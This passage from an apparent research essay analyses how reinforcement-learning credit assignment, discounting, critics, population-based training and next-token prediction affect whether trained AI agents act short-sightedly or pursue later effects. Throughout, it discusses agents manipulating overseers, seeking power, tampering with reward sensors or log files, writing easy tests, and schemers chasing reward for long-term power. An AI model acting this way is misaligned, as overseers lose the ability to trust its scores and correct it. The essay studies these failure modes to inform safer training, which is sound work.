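Ngo believes the second case is closer to the truth. The overseer asks whether each action will lead to a good outcome, so a mistake about the outcome affects all the answers together. Turner replied that this explains why an agent might manipulate its overseer, but not why it would seek power, since manipulation can have narrower aims. Ngo returned to competence, arguing that power helps to reach valuable states, so an overseer who scores actions by how much they help to do this will reward gaining power. An overseer could penalise gaining power in unauthorised ways, but a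 reward could do the same. Turner called this last point the likely crux of the disagreement.

The protection offered by separate judgments therefore depends on how the overseer makes them. Fixed rules, such as a ban on reading certain files, don't depend on a forecast and could stop a plan at any step. Several overseers who reason differently would also be less likely to make the same mistakes. A single overseer who forecasts the whole plan and scores each step by its contribution offers little of the protection Turner has in mind.

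### What the equivalence leaves out

The conversion is a comparison of the best policies under two kinds of training, but real training stops before it reaches the best policy, and one kind is easier to learn from than the other. Shah asks why anyone would turn good approvals back into rewards, since the overseer has already worked out which actions deserve credit and the learner would have to work it out again. Ngo agrees that one-step training would do better after such a conversion. He thinks ordinary training has an advantage only if the overseer can later notice that an earlier score was wrong and add a reward to correct it.

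*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for learners that keep a table of estimated action values, adding shaping rewards produces exactly the same updates as raising the starting estimates by the shaping potential Φ. Adding foresight to the reward in this way is therefore equivalent to changing where the learner's estimates start. If those estimates start too low, the time needed to reach a goal even once may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Two set-ups with the same best policy can therefore produce very different agents after the same amount of training.

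The equivalence also fails if the agent can interfere with its own scores, as Ngo acknowledges. If an agent could overwrite its reward at some later step, a long-horizon learner would have a reason to try to reach that step, while a one-step learner would not systematically do so. Ngo thought this would matter little in practice, because an agent would be unlikely to find a way into the training code by accident, and one that broke in deliberately would already have dangerous intentions. That is plausible for well-protected code but less so for sensors and other parts of the environment that feed into the reward, since the agent in Camera Dropbox learned to block its camera through ordinary training.

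Evan Hubinger raised a different kind of exception. An overseer can train a model to copy the overseer's own answers and score it only by how closely it matches them. The overseer may consider consequences when choosing an answer but never judges the consequences of the model's actions, so the model can't raise its score by persuading the overseer that its action will turn out well. Ngo accepted the point but did not expect imitation to compete with other methods.

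Shah says that someone has to forecast consequences, because nobody can wait a century to score one action, and that developers can't yet trust the agent to do it. He hopes to make the overseer more capable than the agent by building it partly out of AI systems. In a debate between two models, for example, the human judge and one model can together oversee the other. Ngo agrees that plans lasting years or decades need forecasts under either kind of training. For shorter tasks, he would rather keep ordinary training and add some one-step supervision. He also suggests that developers could reward an agent already in use for the results of its actions a week or a month earlier.

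## How strongly training acts on the early steps of a long task

The policy gradient favours PREPARE over TAKE on average, but a training run has a limited number of attempts, and luck affects each one. In a task with a hundred steps, the first choice may affect the return much less than everything that happens afterwards. Whether training removes a short-sighted choice in practice depends on how much reward the choice gives up, how noisy the return is, and how much of the later reward the algorithm credits to that choice.

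### An early choice followed by a hundred steps

Suppose that choosing A over B at an early step raises the return by 2, and that each of the next 100 steps adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The variances add up to 100, so the noise in the return has a standard deviation of 10, which is five times the difference between A and B.

If the policy picks A and B equally often, A has an advantage of +1 and B has an advantage of −1. When noise with a standard deviation of 10 is added, a single attempt moves the policy in the wrong direction about 46% of the time. Training still works eventually, because the useful part of the updates grows in proportion to the number of attempts, while the noise grows only with its square root. After 400 attempts, the useful part is twice the standard deviation of the noise, and the chance that the policy has moved the wrong way overall is about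 2%. With 1,000 later steps instead of 100, it takes 4,000 attempts to reduce the chance to 2%.

The updates for other actions add more noise. A policy uses the same parameters to produce all its actions, and a basic algorithm multiplies the update for each action by the same noisy return. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, estimates that this part of the variance grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns if the turns are nearly independent. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) compares the growth to a random walk and links high variance to training collapse.

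Many tasks for language models end in either success or failure. In these tasks, the noise in the return does not keep growing with the length of the task, but the effect of an early step shrinks. Suppose the first step is essential and 100 later steps must also go right. If each later step is 99% reliable, getting the first step right raises the chance of success from 0 to 37%. If each is 95% reliable, it raises the chance only to 0.6%. *h1* (2025), a paper on teaching models to reason through longer chains of problems, derives a general rule. When success is rare, the signal-to-noise ratio for one step is proportional to the number of attempts times the chance that the whole chain succeeds, so halving that chance doubles the number of attempts needed. Training therefore acts more strongly on early steps as the policy gets better at later ones.

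### Discounting reduces noise and hides distant effects

With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that arrives after 100 steps counts for 0.37 of its value, and one that arrives after 1,000 steps counts for about 0.00004. In the example with A and B, this discount reduces the noise from 10 to about 6.5. If the extra 2 arrives 10 steps after the choice, it still counts as 1.8, so the difference between A and B is easier to detect than without discounting. If the extra 2 arrives after 100 steps, it counts as only 0.73, and the difference is harder to detect than without discounting.

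In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) aim to maximize the undiscounted total reward, but they use discounting to reduce noise and accept some error as a result. They explain that discounting roughly amounts to ignoring any effect that comes much later than 1/(1 − γ) steps after an action, which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Their simulated two-legged robot learned a fast, stable gait, with the best results at discount factors between 0.99 and 0.995. Each time step lasted a hundredth of a second, so training mostly credited actions for effects within the next one or two seconds. That was presumably enough because a badly placed foot makes a robot stumble almost immediately.

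More attempts can overcome noise but not the error from discounting. If PREPARE's reward of 3 arrives n steps later, training at γ = 0.99 credits PREPARE with 3 × 0.99ⁿ. This exceeds TAKE's reward of 1 only if n is at most 109. With a longer delay, the gradient favours TAKE, so further training makes TAKE more likely.

Nota and Thomas prove that the usual discounted update need not follow the gradient of any objective, and they give a formula for what it does. The update raises the discounted value of each state the policy visits, with a weight of 1 for the starting state and 1 − γ for each later visit. It treats how often the policy visits each state as fixed, so an action gets no credit for leading to a good part of the task that is too far ahead to count in the discounted value. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) therefore treats the update as a biased approximation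 to maximizing the undiscounted total. In a revision from October 2026, Nota and Thomas caution that their proof does not directly cover PPO, which improves a temporary objective computed from a fixed batch of attempts.

Developers could avoid all this by setting γ to 1, but the returns can then be too noisy for the algorithm to handle. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) reports training PPO on the dungeon game NetHack for 8 billion steps at each of several discount factors. Scores rose steadily up to γ = 0.9995, which gives a window of about 2,000 steps, and collapsed at higher values, probably because of this noise.

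Nearly all training frameworks for language models set the discount factor γ to 1, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a review of the field. When developers set it lower, the model learns to finish sooner. In an experiment from *GEM* (2025), a small model guessed a number between 1 and 50, with feedback after each guess on whether the answer was higher or lower. Lower discount factors pushed the model towards binary search, the quickest method.

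Discounting can also discourage useful preparation. *ProCredit* (2026) compared groups of successful attempts at the same task. At γ = 0.95 per turn, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of the groups. Recalculating credit for the same attempts at γ = 1 lowered this share to between 5% and 16%. Suppose an extra turn of preparation raises the chance of success from 60% to 62%. At γ = 0.95, the discount for that turn reduces 0.62 to 0.589, which is less than 0.60, so training favours skipping the preparation.

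### What a critic restores and what it distorts

PPO usually relies on a critic, together with a second parameter, λ, that controls how far the algorithm trusts it. Schulman and colleagues call the method generalised advantage estimation. The method credits an action with δ, the critic's error at that step, plus a shrinking share of the later errors:

A_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + ...

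At λ = 0, the advantage estimate is the one used in one-step actor-critic training, and at λ = 1 it is the actual return minus the critic's estimate. A common setting for language models is λ = 0.95 with γ = 1, which gives an error 100 steps later a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006.

Despite that figure, a reward 100 steps away can still count in full towards the first action, because λ shrinks the critic's errors, not the rewards themselves. Suppose PREPARE's reward of 3 arrives 100 steps later. An accurate critic estimates 3 for the state right after PREPARE, so PREPARE gets full credit at once, and the reward causes no further error when it arrives. But if the critic estimates 0 until the reward arrives, the error comes 100 steps late and PREPARE gets only 3 × 0.006 = 0.018. TAKE gets 1, so training favours TAKE even though γ is 1. For training to favour PREPARE, the critic's estimate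 has to reflect the reward within 21 steps.

An accurate critic also makes early choices much easier to evaluate. In the example with A and B, λ = 0.95 reduces the noise from 10 to about 3 and leaves the difference at 2, so about 37 attempts give as clear a result as 400 did before. Schulman and colleagues point out that λ introduces an error only when the critic is wrong, whereas discounting introduces one even when the critic is perfect.

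A bad critic can push training in the wrong direction. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a version of the language model Qwen2.5 on competition mathematics, with each token as one step. Following common practice, they started the critic as a copy of a reward model, which had learned to score finished answers and gave low scores to unfinished ones. The critic's estimates therefore rose as an answer went on, so each token looked like an improvement. These false gains added up most for the earliest tokens. The model's answers became much shorter, and it scored only 5.6% on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

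The researchers then trained the critic on the model's own answers before training the policy, and used full returns (λ = 1) for the critic throughout. With λ = 0.99 for the policy, the score rose to 41.9%. With λ = 1 for the policy as well, it was 29.4%, so the extra noise lowered the score even though credit did not fade with distance.

*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) adjusts λ to the answer's length so that the credit window covers about a twentieth of the answer. For an answer of 10,000 tokens, λ is 0.998, and the error at the last token reaches the first token with a weight of about two billionths. The first tokens therefore depend almost entirely on the critic for credit. The method scored 60% on the 2024 AIME, but 11% without training the critic in advance.

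### The same score for every token

Good critics are hard to train, so many developers use a method that doesn't need one, called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times. The algorithm scores each attempt, subtracts the group's average, often divides by the group's standard deviation, and assigns the result to every token in the attempt. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25. Before any division, every token in a successful attempt gets +0.75 and every token in a failed one gets −0.25.

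The first token of an attempt gets as much credit as the last, so credit does not weaken with distance from the outcome. Useful and useless actions in the same attempt also get equal credit, but training still reinforces a helpful early choice on average, because that choice appears more often in successful attempts.

The number of attempts needed to detect a choice's benefit depends on how many problems it helps with. Suppose a choice raises the chance of success from 20% to 30% and the policy makes it half the time. After about 300 attempts, the difference in success rate is twice its standard error. *VAPO* used batches of 8,192 attempts, 16 at each of 512 problems. A single batch would show the benefit clearly if the choice helped equally in every problem, but if it helped in only one, the policy would need about 19 rounds of 16 attempts at that problem to reach 300.

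An immediate-reward policy would lose reward at many steps of almost every long task, and the updates against it would add up across steps and tasks. So although noise can preserve a particular short-sighted choice for a long time, it does little to preserve a policy that is short-sighted everywhere.

Group comparisons fail completely when every attempt gets the same score, because every advantage is then zero. If the chance of success is 0.6%, as in the chain of steps that were each 95% reliable, all eight attempts fail about 95% of the time, and in those cases training has no effect on the early or late steps.

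### Credit for individual turns

Much recent work tries to identify which steps or turns contributed to success. One approach has the policy finish the task several times from a given point and uses the average score of these rollouts as an estimate of that point's value. The reward for a step is the change in value across it. If two of eight rollouts succeed from the point before a step and six of eight succeed from the point after it, the step earns +0.5. An early step can therefore earn credit immediately, and this credit does not depend on the luck of a single long attempt.

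Zhang describes two well-known methods of this kind for mathematical reasoning. VinePPO replaces PPO's learned critic with averages over rollouts. Math-Shepherd labels a step in a solution as correct if enough rollouts from that step reach the right answer.

Rollouts take a lot of compute, and their estimates are still noisy. In the example above, the +0.5 has a standard error of about 0.22, so eight rollouts would not reliably detect a much smaller effect. Running eight rollouts after each turn of a 64-turn attempt would add 512 partial attempts. For agents that use tools, the algorithm must also restore files and web pages to their earlier state, because feeding the same text back to the model does not reset them.

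Rollout values also depend on what the current policy would do next, so a preparatory step gets a low reward if the policy usually fails to follow it up, as PREPARE did when the policy rarely chose USE. These values would not count as approval under MONA, because they come from actual outcomes.

Other methods need fewer rollouts or none. *TreeHCA* (2026) uses finished attempts to choose which turns to revisit, and samples alternatives only from those turns. *VETTA* (2026) trains one critic to estimate values for both whole turns and single tokens. For tasks in which a checker scores the work after every turn, *TCPO* (2026) separates a turn's immediate effect on the score from its contribution to later repairs. Rewarding only the immediate effect would discourage a turn that temporarily breaks a program so that the model can fix it properly later.

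In *TRACE*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps to add turn-level credit to a single score at the end. They trained agents to answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents, with up to 60 tool calls per attempt. Each training question required evidence from several documents, so whether the agent found the answer could depend on an early search.

They measured progress with a frozen copy of the original model. After each tool call, it calculated the log-probability of the correct answer given everything the agent had found so far. The "gap" is how far the average log-probability per answer token falls below zero. A turn that halves the gap earns log 2, about 0.69, and a redundant search earns nothing.

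A useful search may bring no immediate gain, because it only returns a list of links and the evidence appears when the agent opens a page. Tao and colleagues therefore credited each turn with a weighted average of the gains from that turn and the next two, using weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. If a search gains nothing, the next turn gains 0.69 by halving the gap, and the third turn gains nothing, the search's credit is 0.8 × 0.69 / 2.44, or about 0.23. They added this turn-level credit to the usual group-relative score for the final answer.

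The scores below are for two sizes of the language model Qwen3 on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches in a fixed collection of documents.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 8.4 |
| Final score only | 30.0 | 36.4 |
| Final score and turn-level credit | 35.6 | 42.6 |

Turn-level credit helped both models, but about four-fifths of the total improvement came from training on the final score alone. The agents therefore learned a good deal about long searches even when every token received the same credit. Finer credit does not always help. With the smaller model, a method that compares turns taken from similar states scored 27.7, compared with 30.0 for the final score alone.

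The researchers also varied how many later turns counted toward each turn's credit. Two moderate windows scored 34.7 and 35.6, while the longest scored only 28.9. They suggest that too long a window credits a turn with later progress that had little to do with it. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be due to chance, but the pattern is consistent with a longer window capturing more delayed effects and also more noise.

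### Short-sighted behaviour that could survive

Training could easily miss a valuable early investment that the policy rarely makes. Suppose the policy makes it in one attempt out of 1,000, and the investment raises the chance of success from 20% to 30%. The policy has to make the investment about 84 times before the benefit is twice its standard error, which takes 84,000 attempts. That is about ten batches of the size *VAPO* used if the investment helps in every problem, but more than 5,000 visits to the same problem if it helps in only one. According to *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), rare actions can also cause disproportionately large updates, which amplify the noise. A few unlucky failures could therefore make the policy even less likely to make the investment.

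Effects beyond the credit window are harder to correct, because more attempts don't reveal them. A coding agent might pass every test with a quick fix that makes the program hard to change a month later. If the episode ends when the tests pass and the score ignores how easy the code is to maintain, nothing in training discourages the quick fix. If the fix also saves effort or turns, training may reinforce it. The same can happen within an episode if the discount is steep or the critic's estimates don't account for delayed harm.

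Habits from pretraining, when a model first learns to predict text, could survive if they do little harm to the score. Suppose a model often starts work without reading all the instructions, and this lowers its chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point. With a success rate near 50%, it would take about 4 million attempts for the drop to reach twice its standard error. Random drift or a slight benefit elsewhere could easily outweigh such a small effect. Tao and colleagues think their models already had useful pieces of search behaviour before training, which reinforcement learning then organised into longer searches. This is only indirect evidence about harmful habits, but it is reasonable to expect some of those to survive too. A model could keep such a habit and still plan carefully wherever planning makes a large difference to its reward.

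## Whether one-step training keeps out incentives from later steps

When the discount factor γ is 0, no later reward enters the policy gradient, so the gradient favours TAKE over PREPARE. Developers who want a model to ignore later steps, as in MONA, rely on this. But experiments from 2020 show that other parts of a training system can favour an action for its later effects even when γ is 0.

### A game against one's own previous action

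In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, adapted the game for a single agent that plays against its own previous action. Its reward at each step depends on what it does now and what it did last time:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
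| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

In both rows, defecting earns half a point more than cooperating at the present step. But it also puts the agent in the top row at the next step, where each reward is one point lower. An agent that always defects therefore averages −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperating instead of defecting adds γ − 1/2 to the return, so ordinary training favours cooperating when γ is above 1/2.

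The researchers set the discount factor γ to 0 and wanted the learner to defect. They call the incentive to cooperate "hidden" if the learner does not learn to act on it, and "revealed" if it acts on it more often than chance. A learner fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm, passed. Its policy was a single number that set the probability of defecting, and the agent could not see its previous action. If p is the probability of cooperating, the gradient on the logit for cooperating is −p(1 − p)/2, which is negative for every p strictly between 0 and 1, so training keeps making cooperation less likely.

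In a similar test of supervised learning, a program had to predict two random numbers that each averaged 0. The best prediction for both was 0, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other exactly 0 at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the next prediction easier. Ordinary gradient descent passed this test too.

### Copying the most successful learners

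Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a method for tuning settings such as the learning rate. It trains several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. At fixed intervals, it ranks the learners by performance, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and makes small random changes to the copies' settings. The copies include the learners' parameters, so the method also selects among policies. Each learner still used REINFORCE with γ = 0.

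With this outer loop, the agents often learned to cooperate. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners, and cooperation was more common with larger populations and shorter intervals. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner. With a shorter interval, copying can spread that learner's policy before the gradient makes it much less cooperative. The outer loop also led learners to fail the supervised test.

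One reason is that the outer loop selects over a longer span than the gradient covers. If the interval lasts several steps, a cooperative learner can benefit from its earlier cooperation before the ranking. To test this explanation separately, the researchers replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE algorithm, which adjusted the parameters to raise total reward over the last T steps. The agents learned to cooperate only when T was greater than 1.

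However, population-based training produced cooperation even when it ranked the learners after every step. The researchers attribute this to a correlation between a learner's present and past actions. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time, so it is probably in the bottom row of the table. The ranking compares its reward with those of learners in the top row, so the benefit of its past action raises the rank of its present policy.

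They illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over another learner. At the next step, the new copy earns 1/2 because the learner it replaced had cooperated, but the original defector earns −1/2. Once both have defected twice, they score below the cooperators, and the outer loop starts replacing them with cooperative copies. With one replacement per step, all five learners are cooperative again after the fifth round of copying. Defecting improves a learner's rank for only one step, which is too short for defection to take over the population.

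### Averages that confuse an action with its circumstances

The researchers tested the correlation on its own with Q-learning, which estimates each action's value and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. At γ = 0, each estimate is the action's average immediate reward. If the agent took each action equally often in both rows, defecting would average 0 and cooperating would average −1/2, so it would learn to defect.

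In practice the agent tends to repeat its previous action, so it often cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, or defects after defecting, which earns −1/2. If the estimate for defecting rises above the one for cooperating, the agent starts to defect. It earns 1/2 once and then −1/2 at each further step, which lowers the estimate for defecting until it falls below the one for cooperating again.

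In three of the first five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Across 30 runs, it learned to defect in 20 and failed to in ten. In the failed runs, both estimates were near −0.07, and the failures persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

This result depended on an artificial start. The researchers gave the agent one invented memory of earning −1/2 by defecting after a defection, and began each run as if it had just cooperated. Without such a start, it always learned to defect. The agent also could not see its previous action. With that information, it could have kept separate averages for the two rows and would have found that defecting was better in both. The experiment is therefore a counterexample to the idea that γ = 0 guarantees short-sighted behaviour, but weak evidence that one-step training usually fails. The results with population-based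 training are more worrying because they did not need a special start.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. It moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, in a fixed rotation. If there are more learners than steps between rankings, no learner returns to the same copy before the next ranking. A learner that cooperates then loses half a point, and a full point goes to the learner that arrives next, so cooperating lowers its score by 1.5 points relative to that competitor.

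Context swapping reduced cooperation almost to its level in training without an outer loop, and it prevented every failure in the Q-learning runs. It was less effective with small populations and very short intervals between rankings. With ten learners and a ranking after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The remedy did not work in a more realistic simulation, in which a neural network learned to predict which news articles people would click. The simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article to one type of user increased that type's interest in similar articles, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. So the network could improve its accuracy either by predicting better or by changing its audience into one that was easier to predict.

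The researchers compared 20 networks trained separately with 20 trained under population-based training, which copied the most accurate networks every ten steps. They repeated the comparison 20 times. Accuracy rose faster with copying, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. More accurate networks might change their audience more regardless of copying, so the researchers also compared networks of equal accuracy. The networks under population-based training changed their audience more than the others did above 60% accuracy, but less below it.

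Context swapping had little effect on these changes, and it made learning harder for networks trained without copying. The researchers think the method is unsuitable here because the audiences diverge during training, so a network that suits one may not suit another. Real deployments would often have the same problem, since two companies' code repositories, for example, are not interchangeable copies of one environment.

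### Why learners ignore some of their effects

Gradient descent passed these tests even though cooperation would have brought more reward. *Partial Agency* (Abram Demski, 2019) offers an explanation. Suppose a network could answer one question slightly worse in a way that made the next question much easier. Training would reinforce the part of the network that answered the next question, while the part that made it easier would only be penalized for the worse answer. Other parts can benefit without contributing, and Demski compares them to parasites. Reinforcement learning with credit for later rewards avoids this by tracking which earlier actions helped.

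This also helps to explain Krueger and colleagues' results. Population-based training copies a whole learner, so whatever made the learner cooperate is copied along with whatever later benefited. Context swapping in effect allows free riding again, because the benefit of cooperation goes to a competitor that gave up nothing to produce it.

Rohin Shah, commenting on the essay, traced the effect to learning algorithms' usual assumption that each data point is independent of the others. In supervised learning, a data point is one question with its answer, so the algorithm cannot represent the possibility that one answer changes the next question. In reinforcement learning, a data point is an episode, so the algorithm cannot represent an effect of one episode on the next. On this account, one-step training makes the data points as small as possible.

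Demski thinks the independence assumption helps make the examples clear but is not the cause. Some methods don't use the assumption and predict by averaging many hypotheses, giving more weight to those that have been more accurate. If the leading hypothesis made worse predictions now to make future data easier to predict, a minor hypothesis could benefit from the easier data without having made the worse predictions. The minor hypothesis would gain weight until the leading one had too little influence to change the data.

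The protection is weaker if the same part of the network both sets up the opportunity and exploits it, because a reward at the second step would then reinforce the part that acted at the first. Demski considers this arrangement generally fragile, but notes that a planner inside the network could be such a part and might have few competitors able to use its strategy. Evan Hubinger raised the related doubt that training may find a far-sighted algorithm more easily than one that ignores some of its own effects. Demski replied that far-sighted algorithms should still lose eventually if acting on foresight lowers their score. This reply does not cover a far-sighted model that gives the same answers as a short-sighted one during training.

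### Selection by developers

Population-based training automates selection that developers also do by hand. They try several settings, save checkpoints (copies of the model at different points in training), release the best-performing one, and revise the method if the results are poor. If they judge performance over whole tasks, these choices can favour a model for the later effects of its actions, even if every gradient update used γ = 0.

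The prisoner's dilemma shows how this could happen. A policy that cooperates with probability p earns an average of p/2 − 1/2 per step. Suppose training at γ = 0 lowers p from 0.5 at an early checkpoint to 0.1 at a later one. The early checkpoint averages −0.25 and the later one −0.45, so developers who kept the higher-scoring checkpoint would undo most of the effect of training.

They would make this mistake even though they compared only immediate rewards, because each policy's earlier actions affect the situations in which it earns those rewards. They could avoid it by scoring both checkpoints on the same situations, half following cooperation and half following defection. The average score would then be −p/2, or −0.25 for the early checkpoint and −0.05 for the later one, so they would keep the later one. But a test on fixed situations does not show whether an agent can complete a long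 task by itself, which is usually what developers most want to know.

The proof that MONA removes control incentives does not cover these choices, because it concerns only what counts towards the score for one action. Suppose developers trained ten coding agents with MONA and released the one whose programs passed the most of its own tests. If one agent happened to write easy tests, they would probably choose it. The danger is smaller than in population-based training, which repeats the selection many times and continues training the copies. A developer who chooses once among ten models can only pick a behaviour that already exists. Years of revisions based on whole-task results could have a larger effect, though I know of no experiment that measures it.

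Researchers have since proposed applying the game to language models. If they only described the rules in a prompt, a model might cooperate because it was imitating people who plan ahead, and the result would be hard to interpret. Fine-tuning the model on the game with γ = 0 would be a clearer test, because cooperation would then have to persist despite gradient updates that discourage it.

### Next-token prediction

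Before any reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict each next token of existing text. This resembles one-step training, because each prediction has its own score and doesn't change the text that follows. In *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, janus (2023) argues that such training still makes a model prepare for later tokens, but gives it no incentive to make the text easier to predict.

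The preparation comes from the design of the transformer, the network behind most language models. At each position in a text, a transformer computes internal results that later positions can use. Training minimises the sum of the prediction errors ℓ_j over all positions j. The gradient therefore includes the effect of θ_i, the parameters as used at position i, on ℓ_j for every j from i onwards. When j is later than i, this term adjusts the computation at position i to improve the prediction at position j.

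In a comment on janus's essay, Caspar Oesterheld separates the two effects with a small model. A shared component processes the input, and two others use its output to predict two numbers in sequence, one each. Training adjusts the shared component to reduce both errors, so it may give up some accuracy on the first number to gain more on the second. The component that predicts the first number is trained only on its error for that number. Suppose the task is to give the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and then the eleventh, 89. The first predictor could help the second by answering 55.0000000000034, which encodes the ninth number, 34, in the decimals. Training would remove the extra digits because they make the first answer less accurate. The second predictor would not receive them during training either, because it is given the true first number.

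Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much the preparation matters by removing from training the terms that connect later errors to earlier computation. They first used an artificial task in which each position received a random number. The network usually had to repeat that number, but occasionally had to add up a function of the previous ten numbers, which was too difficult to compute all at once. Ordinary training taught the network to compute the function for each number as it arrived, even when a sum was due at only 1% of positions and more than 90% of the results were never used. In that case its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the network trained without the terms for later errors.

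The effect on ordinary text was much smaller. A version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters had a prediction error of 3.28 after normal training and 3.40 when trained without the later terms. A version that could not use information from earlier positions had an error of 5.33. Training without the later terms therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of earlier text. Wu and colleagues conclude that, at this size, most of what helps later predictions is a by-product of predicting the next token.

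When the researchers repeated the comparison on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, preparation mattered more in the larger ones. janus reports the same pattern from informal experiments on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, but gives no figures.

A similar effect could occur when developers train a language-model agent one step at a time. The second step's input includes the text of the first, so the second update can change how the network processes that earlier text. This update does not reward the first action for having helped, but the same parameters produce both actions, so the network may get better at preparing for later steps anyway. Blocking the gradients that pass through the earlier text would prevent this, but it would probably reduce performance, and by more as models get larger.

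### How far ahead language models plan

More recently, researchers have looked for plans inside trained models. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model represented the word "rabbit" before it began the next line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". In a sample of 25 poems, inserting a representation of another word made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

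Maar and colleagues found similar effects in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They changed a model's internal state at the end of the first line, which altered both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In one example, the second line changed from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, apply a stricter definition of planning. A plan must cause the model both to produce a particular word or idea later and to choose earlier words that fit it. They tested this with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model must anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". Among versions of the language model Qwen-3 with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, only the largest did this reliably. In rhyming couplets, changing the larger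 models' planned rhyme often changed the last word, but the new words before it did not make the new rhyme easier to reach. They conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in the largest version they studied.

Smaller models may also store the rhyme in a different place. In *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), Jacopin tested four models with 0.6 billion to 2.6 billion parameters at the line break, where Claude 3.5 Haiku's plan had appeared. Replacing the entire internal state there with one from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Maar and colleagues also intervened at the last word of the previous line, which may be why they could redirect the rhyme in small models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) supports this explanation by reporting that information about the coming rhyme appears at the line break only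 in larger models.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) finds that models trained only on next-token prediction look a few tokens ahead on some tasks and further on tasks that require it. Training on a one-step score can therefore still produce some planning, as long as the planning improves predictions.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that next-token training still puts less pressure on a model to plan than reinforcement learning does. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an", so the mistake does not affect the next prediction. A model that learns from its own writing has to continue from "a". They did not test this, but it fits the policy gradient, which credits an early token with the reward for the whole answer. MONA withholds such credit between steps but not between the tokens of a single step, so it could still teach a model to plan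 within each step.

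## What separates motives that earn the same reward

Training with a single final reward and no discounting favors neither a current-action policy nor an episode-reward policy. A trained model might still have only one of the two motives, but something other than reward would have to determine which. The difference would show in situations where the two motives conflict. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, an essay on the motives that models act on during training, argues that training generally leaves motives less settled than actions.

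### The behavioural selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris offer a way to think about such ties in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They draw a graph for a coding agent, with arrows from causes to effects. The agent's actions determine how many test cases its program passes and what score it gets from a reward model, a program that rates its answers. The reward is the sum of these two numbers. Reward leads to influence in deployment, meaning that the computations behind the actions still shape the model's behaviour when people use it. That influence has further effects, such as long-term power.

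A motive's fitness is how much the actions it favours bring about its own influence in deployment. We can often judge this from where the motive's goal sits on the graph. Mallen and Shlegeris find three kinds of motive with the highest possible fitness. The first kind is the fitness-seekers described earlier, such as a policy that wants reward. Schemers want something that selection leads to, such as long-term power, so they seek reward as a means to it. Optimal kludges are bundles of narrower drives, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, that together produce the best behaviour when each has the right weight.

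An agent can also want something that accompanies reward but doesn't cause it. Suppose it wants a high number in the log file where the trainers record reward. If its best option is to pass more tests, training reinforces it, because passing tests raises both the number and the reward. But if it can edit the log file directly, it can get the high number without any reinforcement.

Current-action and episode-reward policies are both fitness-seekers. The essay compares its method to Bayesian inference, which updates the odds between two hypotheses by multiplying them by how much better one predicted the evidence than the other. When two motives have the same fitness, the multiplier is 1, so the outcome depends on whatever made one of them more likely to begin with.

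But a small difference in fitness could soon outweigh a large initial advantage. Suppose one task in a hundred gives a current-action policy 1 more point of credit than an episode-reward policy, as writing notes for the next turn did in the earlier example, so that the average difference is 0.01. If each update multiplied the current-action motive's odds by e^0.01, a motive that started at odds of 1 to 100 would reach even odds after about 460 updates. Real updates are usually smaller, but the calculation shows why the tie-breaking influences matter mostly where conflicts in training are very rare or absent.

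MONA scores each action by an overseer's judgement. This removes the graph's arrow from outcomes to reward, which makes it less rewarding to pursue outcomes for their own sake. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that this does not change the fitness of schemers. A model that wants power after training can seek the overseer's approval as readily as it would have sought a good outcome.

### Influences other than reward

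Mallen and Shlegeris list several such influences, which they call "implicit priors". They use them mainly to compare reward-seeking with scheming and with bundles of habits, but most of them also bear on how far ahead a reward-seeking model looks.

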